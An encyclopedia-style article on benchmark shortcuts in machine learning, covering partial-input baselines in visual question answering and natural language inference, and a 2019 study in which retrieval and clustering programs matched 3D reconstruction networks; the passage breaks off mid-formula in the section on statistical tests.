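# Benchmark shortcuts: when simple baselines match learned systems, and how to test what a benchmark measures

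## What a benchmark score is meant to show

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing systems. People usually take a high score as evidence of a skill. If a program labels photographs of animals correctly, for example, they conclude that it can recognise animals. The score is poor evidence if a system can earn it without the skill, and a way of doing that is called a shortcut. Researchers have found shortcuts in tests of vision, language, biology and brain decoding. A common warning sign is a simple method that does as well as an elaborate one on the same test. In 2019, for instance, programs that only classified a photograph or looked up a stored shape did as well as neural networks built to reconstruct 3D objects from single photographs.

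### The parts of a benchmark

Most current AI systems learn from examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit examples whose right answers people already know. These examples are the training set. Developers keep further examples, the test set, out of training so that a program cannot pass by storing the answers. A metric then turns the program's test answers into a number, the simplest being accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set, and the resulting programs are ranked by their scores on the test set.

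A score means little without a comparison. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four. A baseline is a simpler method that researchers run on the same test for comparison. The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, which always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule, and it can score far above chance. If 90 of 100 chest scans come from healthy patients, a program that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 90%. A network with 91% accuracy on those scans is far above chance but barely improves on that program.

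### From score to skill

A benchmark's construct is the skill or property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to give short answers to the problems, and its metric counts exact matches with the right answer. Hardly anyone needs those particular problems solved. Similarly, Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that real uses of image recognition go far beyond the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both benchmarks are valuable for what a good score suggests about other problems or images. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim about the construct. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried to assess it by checking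 benchmarks against other measurements.

Some critics think the claims are too broad. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that a finite, specific collection of examples cannot represent anything as vague as "visual understanding". Shortcuts are a different problem, and they can undermine even a narrow claim, such as that a network can tell a cow from a camel in ordinary photographs.

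The inference from score to skill has a premise that usually goes unstated. A system scored well; a system without the skill would have scored clearly lower; so the system probably has the skill. Take away the middle step and the conclusion no longer follows. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of skill after the test = odds before the test × P(score if skilled) ÷ P(score if unskilled)

If 90 in 100 systems with the skill would reach a certain score, but only 3 in 100 systems without it would, then reaching that score multiplies the odds that a system has the skill by 30. If 90 in 100 systems without the skill would also reach it, the multiplier is 1, and even a high score is no evidence of the skill.

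According to Nguyen, a benchmark result can be trusted only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the concept that the benchmark's designers had in mind. A model can score well without the skill being tested if it has memorized the answers or relies on some other feature of the data that happens to correlate with the right answer.

### A worked example

In a textbook example, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches because it has learned "a simple cheat", classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

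For example, a test set might hold 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One program uses only the background to classify them. Networks A and B have the same overall score.

| Photographs | Number | Right: background program | Right: network A | Right: network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 447 | 470 |
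| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 446 | 470 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 940 (94%) | 940 (94%) |

Network A does about equally well wherever the animal stands, so the background cannot explain its score. Network B behaves like the background program, apart from a few errors. On a leaderboard, both score 94%, far above the chance level of 50%, but we can't tell from that score whether either network recognises cows, because a program that uses only the background gets 95%. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the 50 unusual photographs, which make up only 5% of the test and so have little effect on the average.

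A higher score of 99% would show that the network used something besides the background. It would have 990 right answers, of which at most 950 could come from the usual photographs, so it must have got at least 40 of the 50 unusual ones right. It may not have used the animal's shape, though. If the camel photographs came from a different camera, for example, the network could have used differences in how the two cameras render an image.

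Holding back a test set does not help here, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and contain the same correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the routine practice of shuffling data before splitting it, which destroys the information about where each example came from. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in the pictures from one country and 90% in those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cow and grass is unstable, but shuffling the two sets together hides it.

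Real systems show this effect. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. The service labelled the cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two beach photographs. Three photographs prove little, but the paper also reports a proper experiment with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A network trained on images from some locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from locations not used in training, though the mix of species was similar.

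The background seems to explain only part of the increase in errors at new locations. When the researchers cropped the images to the animal, errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Lighting and camera angle also vary between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Shortcut learning occurs when a system learns such a rule instead of the one its developers intended.

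In a very small demonstration, researchers trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit that data: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right rule, although people expect it to be.

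Whether a correlation counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the developer wanted the program to learn. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that grass may really go with cows in the world at large, but the developer of a cow classifier wanted it to learn something else. In medicine, learning the wrong thing can be dangerous. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

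Psychologists met the problem long before computer scientists did. In early twentieth-century Berlin, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to read and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody present did. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

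Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule of caution from animal psychology, to machines. Under their version, researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule places the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability. It is not evidence that a particular network lacks the ability, and Geirhos and colleagues state that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

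Bigger models and more data have not solved this problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about real photographs in which a misleading cue suggests a wrong answer, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. They tested 15 vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The models' accuracies ranged from 15% to 38%, all below the chance level of about 41%, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions.

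The researchers built the set from questions that GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had already got wrong, so its low score was almost guaranteed. The failures of the other 14 models are more informative. The set also doesn't show how common such errors are. GPT-4o first screened its own 11,225 mistakes, and human reviewers then accepted 194 as caused by a misleading cue.

Yang and colleagues trained one model further on images with misleading cues. Its accuracy on kinds of cue it had not seen rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. They interpret the drop as a sign that part of the model's normal score had come from shortcuts. That is plausible, though narrow retraining can also damage a model in other ways.

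*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers small open models such as Qwen3.5-9B, sorts photographs by whether they show an object and whether they show its usual surroundings. A model that reports the object in a photograph showing only the surroundings may well be relying on context.

### Why a simple baseline might match

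When a simple baseline matches a sophisticated system, one explanation is that the test contains a shortcut. In the cow photographs, the baseline scores 95% from the background, and the network's 94% could come from the background too. But there are three other explanations, and they lead to different conclusions, so the match alone doesn't show that the system uses a shortcut.

A simple program may match a large network because the task is easy. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was used for years to test new methods. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers now regard it as too easy. If a simple program reads digits nearly as well as a large network, both may really have the skill, and the test may just be too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones. Researchers can tell an easy task from a shortcut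 by changing the suspected cue while keeping the task the same. If the cows are shown on sand instead of grass, a program that relies on the background will do much worse, while a simple program that measures the animal's outline will do as well as before.

A metric may also give good and poor answers the same score. Suppose the task is to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a cow, and the metric is the share of pixels marked correctly. If the cow fills 4% of the picture, a program that marks nothing scores 96%. A program that finds the whole cow but also marks a patch of grass of the same size scores 96% too, though its answer is far more useful. The tie doesn't depend on a misleading cue in the photographs, so new photographs of the same sort would not help. A different metric would, such as the number of correctly marked cow pixels divided by the number of pixels that belong to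 the cow or that the program marked as cow. Under this metric, the program that marks nothing scores 0% and the one that finds the cow scores 50%.

The last possibility is that earlier comparisons used weak baselines. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes beating the best previous result as the "iron rule" of machine learning, the main way to justify a new method. Researchers therefore have more reason to tune the new method than its rivals. If a team spends months tuning a network to reach 94% and runs an older program once, on its default settings, for 70%, the network appears to be a large advance. Suppose somebody later tunes the older program and it also reaches 94%. The test may still be sound, and both programs may recognise cows, but the comparison no longer supports the claim that the network's extra complexity improved its score.

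These explanations can occur together. A crude metric makes a shortcut easier to miss, and a weak baseline hides both problems. The cases from 3D vision, brain decoding, biology and question answering differ in which explanations apply, and we can't tell which do just from a simple baseline matching a learned system's score.

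## 2015–2019: tests passed with part of the input missing

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in several fields found that very simple programs did well on their standard tests. One program described photographs but could not write new sentences. Others ignored information that the task seemed to require, such as the picture a question was about.

### Copied captions and repeated poses

An image captioning system writes a sentence describing a photograph. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) tested a retrieval baseline, a method that answers a test item by returning a stored training example. The baseline stored 82,783 images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with five human captions each. For a new photograph, it found the 80 or 90 most similar training images, pooled their captions and returned the caption whose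 wording had most in common with the others. The chosen caption was usually general enough to fit many similar pictures.

The main automatic metric, BLEU, counts the sequences of one to four words that a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same image. The copying program scored 26.0, compared with 25.7 for a network that composed new captions. On the official test set, the copying program ranked second or third of eight systems by most metrics.

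Human judges found a difference that BLEU scores had not shown. They rated the network's caption at least as good as a human-written one for 34.0% of images, compared with 27.6% for the copied caption. BLEU was a poor guide to quality, since copied captions scored 27.9 on the official test set and human-written captions scored 21.7.

The choice of test photographs also helped the copying program. When Devlin and colleagues sorted the photographs by their similarity to the training images, the program beat the network on the most similar ones but lost on the least similar. The average score did not show the network's advantage on new scenes. The researchers suggested collecting test photographs with different search terms, so that fewer would resemble the training set.

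In human motion prediction, a program receives a short recording of a person's movements and predicts the poses that follow. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) compared three published networks with a "zero-velocity" baseline, which repeats the last pose it received. Error was the distance between predicted and true joint angles, measured for four activities at four moments between 80 and 400 milliseconds ahead. The baseline had the smallest error in all 16 comparisons. For people in a discussion, its error after 80 milliseconds was 0.31, and the best network's was 1.22.

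The networks did badly because their first predicted pose jumped away from the last real one, whereas people barely move in 80 milliseconds. The networks' developers had added random noise during training to make long predictions more stable, and Martinez and colleagues found that this made the first frame worse. The evaluation was flawed because it compared the networks with each other and left out an obvious baseline, not because the test data contained a misleading cue.

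Martinez and colleagues then built a network that predicts the change from the last pose instead of the whole pose. For walking, its error at 400 milliseconds was 0.81, compared with 1.15 for the baseline. For discussion, the baseline's error was still slightly lower, at 1.04 against 1.09, though each figure averages only eight test sequences.

Later networks did better. On another set of recordings, *PVRED* (2019) had an error of 0.47 when predicting walking 560 milliseconds ahead, compared with 1.10 for the frozen pose, but the two were almost equal when predicting jumping one second ahead. Researchers still use the baseline as a check. *KOALA* (2026), which predicts movement from WiFi signals, had an error of 65.7 millimetres one second ahead, compared with 91.9 millimetres for repeating its estimate of the starting pose.

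### Questions answered without the image

Researchers run a partial-input baseline, also called a blind baseline, by withholding information that the task supposedly requires and measuring how well a system still scores. In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a photograph, so the obvious thing to withhold is the photograph.

The best-known dataset for this task, VQA, had 614,000 questions about 204,000 images. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that the answer could often be guessed from the question alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the picture showed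 one.

Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each question a second picture. They showed workers the original picture, the question and 24 similar pictures, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the original showed a red fire hydrant, a worker might pick a picture of a yellow one. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. The table gives accuracies on the original and balanced datasets, with each network trained on the matching training set.

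| Program | Original VQA | Balanced VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% |
| Network given only the question | 48.2% | 43.0% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA competition, given question and image | 60.4% | 59.1% |

The balanced training set was about twice as large, which helped the networks. Without retraining, the competition winner fell to 54.2% on the balanced questions, so it had relied partly on the old answer patterns.

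A program can score 43% without the image even on a balanced test. It gives the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it can get one of them right and reach about 50%. The balancing was also incomplete. Workers could not find a suitable second picture for 22% of the questions, such as one asking the colour of a banana, and in about 9% of cases the new answer was the same as the old one.

A much stricter test counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A program that ignores the image always fails this test when the two answers differ. One network that did receive the images got both answers right for 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data and 17.7% after training on the balanced data, although its ordinary accuracy on the balanced questions was above 50%.

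### Natural language inference without the premise

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. There are usually three labels:

- Entailment: the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is true.
- Contradiction: the hypothesis is definitely false if the premise is true.
- Neutral: the hypothesis might be true or false.

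Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Then the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The relation depends on both sentences, so a system given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Two groups reported in 2018 that classifiers given only the hypothesis did far better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. On SNLI, a dataset of more than 500,000 sentence pairs, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from more varied writing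 and speech, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, showing it only the hypothesis from each example. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and gave that label every time on the other four. The table shows a selection of the results.

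| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Written by crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Filled-in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

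The gains were largest where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers wrote one sentence per label for each premise, and many used the same strategies. To contradict a caption, they denied it or wrote that somebody was sleeping. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and 108 containing "sleeping", 88% of them contradictions. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a detail, so "because" and "tall" became clues to the neutral label, and the sentences tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this. The sentences about the running dogs come from the official SNLI guidelines, which show workers an entailment with "animals" and "outdoors" and a neutral sentence with an added purpose.

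Other datasets had other cues. In FN+, a program had replaced words, and bad replacements often left a sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 entailed and 50 non-entailed hypotheses that their network had labelled correctly. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. In SPR, the network seemed to use ordinary knowledge. It correctly classified "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. This is a kind of language understanding, but not inference from a premise.

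A strong hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show that systems given both sentences ignore the premise. To look for evidence that they do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. One of the best networks of the time scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such networks rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap fits that conclusion, but the easy items may also be easier for a system that uses both sentences, and the network must have used something other than those cues to score 72.7% on items the classifier always got wrong.

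Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a more direct test. They took items that simple models had got right and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, where the hypothesis described a girl riding an ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara. RoBERTa, a language network trained on ordinary SNLI data, got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten SNLI items right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Overall, the network used the premise even though its training data was full of cues.

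### Why a failed baseline proves little

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains that some patterns are visible only when the premise and hypothesis are read together.

A test with four items is enough to show it. Every label below is correct, but some of the sentences lack a full stop.

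| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on. | The lamp is lit. | Entailment |
| The lamp is on. | The lamp is unlit | Contradiction |
| The lamp is off | The lamp is lit. | Contradiction |
| The lamp is off | The lamp is unlit | Entailment |

Each premise and each hypothesis appears once with each label, so a program given only one of the two sentences can get at most two of the four items right, which is chance. A program given both sentences can get all four right by ignoring the words and comparing the punctuation. It answers "entailment" if both sentences end with a full stop or neither does, and "contradiction" otherwise. Adding the missing full stops would expose this shortcut, because the program would then answer "entailment" every time and score 50%, while a program that used the sentences' meaning would still get all four right.

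Feng and colleagues built a larger version by adding code words to SNLI, so that a code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis revealed the label only in combination. They also looked for such patterns in the real data. A hypothesis-only network scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, correctly labelling about 15% of the items it had got wrong. For example, it labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, correctly, with only the word "camera" from the premise, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. Some of the gain may not come from shortcuts, since a last noun such as "beach" can give relevant information about the scene.

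SNLI contains another cue of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues report that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, but in only 0.2% of other pairs. Since the labels are about equally common, a program that labeled all such pairs "entailment" would be right about more than 95% of them. It would also label "the dog bit the man" as entailed by "the man bit the dog". A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect this shortcut because it doesn't see the premise.

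Dataset builders still sometimes read too much into a failed baseline. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports that language models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences. The result is good evidence against obvious cues in the hypotheses, but it doesn't rule out cues that depend on both sentences.

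### What became of the datasets

Balanced VQA still contained shortcuts. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched its training set for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the image. Even the best systems did poorly on the test questions for which these rules give a wrong answer.

Another repair, VQA-CP, split the balanced questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all the methods published for it were designed to do well on that particular test set, which defeated its purpose. Audits from 2024 to 2026 of newer image and video questions still begin by withholding the image or video.

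Deleting the easy items doesn't fix a natural language inference dataset, because it can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if "no" marks contradictions and someone removes every contradiction containing it, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues instead collected new items, called ANLI, in three rounds. Workers wrote hypotheses to fool a trained network, and other people checked the labels. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger network for the next group of workers to fool.

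Cues in the hypothesis were weaker in ANLI than in SNLI, but still present. A network that read only the hypothesis scored 71.4% on SNLI and between 42.8% and 49.7% on the three rounds of ANLI, where chance is 33%. In the last two rounds, a network that also read the premise scored only about two points higher. The systems of 2019 did poorly on ANLI, but their scores were still weak evidence of whether they used the premise.

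Today's large language models do much better, and they still benefit from the old cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (normal accuracy − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, with chance at 33%, keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy. The seven models that answered without first reasoning step by step kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. The one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, kept similar shares on both.

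The models might have done well on MultiNLI because they had seen its items in training. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, some in the style of MultiNLI and some without its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, which removed words such as "not" and "no", all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the items without cues. Memory cannot explain this, though the comparison is imperfect because the items without cues also had longer hypotheses and most items were labelled by a single volunteer. With the sentences intact, the models correctly answered between 93% and 98% of the items without cues, so they can draw these inferences when the familiar cues are missing.

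## 2019: retrieval and classification match 3D reconstruction networks

*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) compared three leading neural networks that produce a 3D model of an object from one picture with two programs that could not build a new shape for the picture. One program looked up a shape in the training set, and the other returned an average of similar training shapes. The lookup program had the best average score, and the averaging program beat two of the three networks. This resembled a 2015 result in image captioning, where captions copied from similar photographs scored as well as newly composed ones.

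### Recognition and reconstruction

Single-view 3D reconstruction means producing a 3D model of an object from a single image. An image of a chair doesn't record how far away each part is or show the chair's far side. Many shapes could produce the same image, so a program needs further information to choose among them.

Tatarchenko and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a 3D shape from an image. In reconstruction, a program infers the particular object's shape from cues in the image, such as shading, texture, perspective and shadows. For example, a curved surface gets darker as it turns away from a lamp, so the change in brightness indicates how it curves. In recognition, a program identifies the kind of object and returns a typical or stored shape.

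Suppose a picture shows an office chair with one armrest much shorter than the other. A program that only recognises objects would probably return an ordinary office chair with equal armrests, while a program that reconstructs the chair's shape would make one armrest short. But if the backrest hides the short armrest, nothing in the picture shows its length, and an ordinary chair is a sensible guess.

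The researchers therefore treat recognition and reconstruction as the ends of a spectrum and expect the most accurate programs to combine the two. Recognition becomes a shortcut only when people take a score as evidence of reconstruction.

### What researchers thought the networks did

Early programs for this task used a single cue, such as shading, and recovered only the visible surface. By 2016, neural networks were reconstructing whole objects, including the hidden parts. In these networks, an encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into a shape.

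*3D-R2N2* (Choy, Xu and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early 3D reconstruction network. Its encoder reduces a 127 × 127 pixel image to 1,024 numbers, which its decoder expands into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of voxels, the 3D counterparts of pixels. The network estimates the probability that each voxel is part of the object, and the voxels whose probability exceeds a threshold form the solid shape.

The usual metric for such shapes is intersection over union (IoU), the same measure that separated the two cow-marking programs, applied to voxels instead of pixels. For a predicted shape A and a true shape B, it is

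IoU(A, B) = voxels in both A and B ÷ voxels in A, in B or in both

If the true shape fills 1,000 voxels, the prediction fills 900, and they share 760, the union has 1,140 voxels and the IoU is 760/1,140, or 0.67. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that do not overlap score 0.

Scores on this metric rose steadily. *Matryoshka Networks* (Richter and Roth, 2018) reports mean IoU over 13 object classes on the small grid as 0.56 for 3D-R2N2, 0.60 for a 2017 network and about 0.64 for its own two networks.

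Researchers believed these networks did more than look up shapes. Choy and colleagues contrasted their network with earlier methods that matched a known shape to the picture. Richter and Roth described the field as trying to mimic the human ability to reconstruct a shape from one image. In *AtlasNet* (2018), Groueix, Fisher and colleagues mentioned retrieval only briefly, objecting that it requires "having an exact instance in the corpus".

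Recognition without reconstruction could also explain some earlier published results. When Choy and colleagues gave their network a picture showing only the front of a truck, it produced a sedan, the most common shape in the car class. It corrected the shape after receiving more views. A sedan is a reasonable guess from the front alone, but a program that only recognises cars would also return one.

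Tatarchenko, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2017), in *Octree Generating Networks*, trained a decoder without images, giving it only an identification number for each of about 7,500 cars. It reproduced those cars with an IoU of up to 0.90, so a decoder can store training shapes. When given a mixture of two identification numbers, it produced a plausible car in between. Such a decoder could therefore produce the shape even if an encoder supplied little more than the identity of a similar car.

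### The test and the three networks

The shapes in the 2019 study came from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models of everyday objects. Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues (*ShapeNet*, 2015) gathered the models from public websites, sorted them into categories, and aligned them within each category so that all chairs, for example, stand upright and face the same way.

Many earlier studies had used only the 13 largest classes, but Tatarchenko and colleagues used all 55, partly to test whether class size affected the scores. They randomly split the shapes in each class into 70% for training, 10% for validation (used to choose settings) and 20% for testing. They then rendered each shape from five random viewpoints, ranging from level with the object to 50 degrees above it.

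The true shapes were grids of 128 × 128 × 128, about 2.1 million voxels. That is 64 times as many as in the usual grid, so fine details such as chair legs could affect the score. The researchers chose three networks that produce different kinds of output:

- OGN, the octree network from 2017, produces voxels. An octree starts with one large cell and divides it into eight only if it is partly full and partly empty. Large uniform regions then need very little memory. At 256 voxels a side, OGN's developers needed 0.54 gigabytes, compared with 9.98 for a full grid.
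- Matryoshka Networks produce depth maps, which record how far each line of sight travels before it meets the object. Six maps from different sides give a solid shape. Further sets of maps remove or add material inside it, like the layers of a Russian doll.
- AtlasNet produces surfaces by bending flat squares around the object, like strips of papier-mâché. Its training minimises the distances between points on the predicted surface and points on the true one. The researchers had to convert its surfaces into solids before they could compute IoU.

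The study's two lead authors, Maxim Tatarchenko and Stephan Richter, were criticising their own earlier work. Tatarchenko was the first author of the OGN paper and Richter of the Matryoshka paper, so they had little reason to make those two networks look bad.

### Two programs that only recognise

The clustering baseline sorts the training shapes into groups and learns which group an image belongs to. The researchers built it in four steps:

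1. They reduced each training shape to 32 voxels a side and sorted the shapes into 500 groups with an algorithm called K-means. K-means starts with 500 provisional centres and assigns each shape to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both operations until the groups stop changing.
2. They averaged the full-resolution shapes in each group. If six of ten chairs fill a voxel, its average is 0.6.
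3. They turned each average into a solid shape by filling every voxel above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 and kept the one that gave the highest mean IoU with the shapes in the group.
4. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that had already learned from ImageNet's photographs, to predict the group from the image.

The average of a group of shapes v₁ to v_N is m = (v₁ + … + v_N) ÷ N. The threshold τ maximises the mean of IoU(m > τ, v) over the group. For a new image, the program predicts a group and returns its solid average. It can produce only 500 different shapes, about nine per class, and it cannot adjust any of them to fit the image.

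The retrieval baseline instead returns an individual training shape. It adapts a method that Yangyan Li and colleagues published in 2015, and it also takes four steps:

1. The researchers computed the IoU between every pair of training shapes, again at the low resolution. This gave each shape a row of numbers recording its similarity to every other shape. Two similar armchairs have similar rows.
2. They compressed each row to 512 numbers, called a descriptor, with principal component analysis. This technique keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most from shape to shape.
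3. They trained another ResNet-50 to predict a shape's descriptor from its image. The training maximised the cosine similarity between the predicted descriptor a and the true descriptor b, which is (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional.
4. For a new image, the program predicts a descriptor and returns the training shape that matches it best.

This kind of descriptor can encode a lot about a shape. Richter and Roth had earlier trained a decoder on compressed lists of each car's similarity to other cars. It reconstructed cars held out of training with a mean IoU of 0.81, without using any images.

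Both baselines need a large network and plenty of training, so they are less simple than repeating the last pose in motion prediction. They are simple in the narrower sense that every shape they can return exists before they receive the test image.

The researchers also computed an oracle nearest neighbour, the training shape with the highest IoU to the true shape. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the true shape, but it shows how well retrieval would do if it always chose the best training shape.

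### The scores

Retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU of any usable method and came first in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. The oracle was well ahead of every other method. The methods ranked in much the same order from class to class, so their similar averages did not come from each method excelling at different kinds of object.

None of the usable methods was very accurate. Half of the shapes that the retrieval program returned had an IoU below 0.43, and three-quarters were below 0.66.

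In most classes, the networks' shapes looked much like the clustering program's. Clustering did badly on many chairs and tables because thin legs in slightly different places disappear when shapes are averaged. Retrieved shapes usually looked best because they had the fine detail of a finished 3D model, even when that detail belonged to a different object.

The number of training shapes in a class had almost no correlation with the class's mean IoU. The correlation was between −0.06 and 0.09 for every method, including the oracle. This is a little surprising, since a retrieval method should benefit from having more shapes to choose from. The likely reason is that some large classes are also very varied. In Richter and Roth's earlier tests, their network scored 0.80 on cars and 0.41 on tables, although the collection had more tables (8,509) than cars (7,496). Tatarchenko and colleagues concluded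 that researchers had no good reason to test only the 13 largest classes.

Part of retrieval's lead may be unrelated to recognition. Its descriptors were built from IoU, the metric used for the ranking, while the three networks were trained on other measures of error. AtlasNet was especially disadvantaged because it was trained for accurate surfaces, not overlapping solids. The baselines also used a ResNet-50 encoder, whereas Groueix and colleagues had used the smaller ResNet-18 for AtlasNet. A fairer comparison would give every method the same encoder. These differences could explain why retrieval won, but the old interpretation of the scores still fails because retrieval came first without being able to build a new shape.

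### The statistical tests

Two methods can have the same average score even if one gets every object half right and the other gets half of them perfect and fails on the rest. The researchers therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. They drew a 50-bin histogram of the IoU scores for each class and method, and compared every pair of methods with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

This test normally takes two samples of scores and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

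D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

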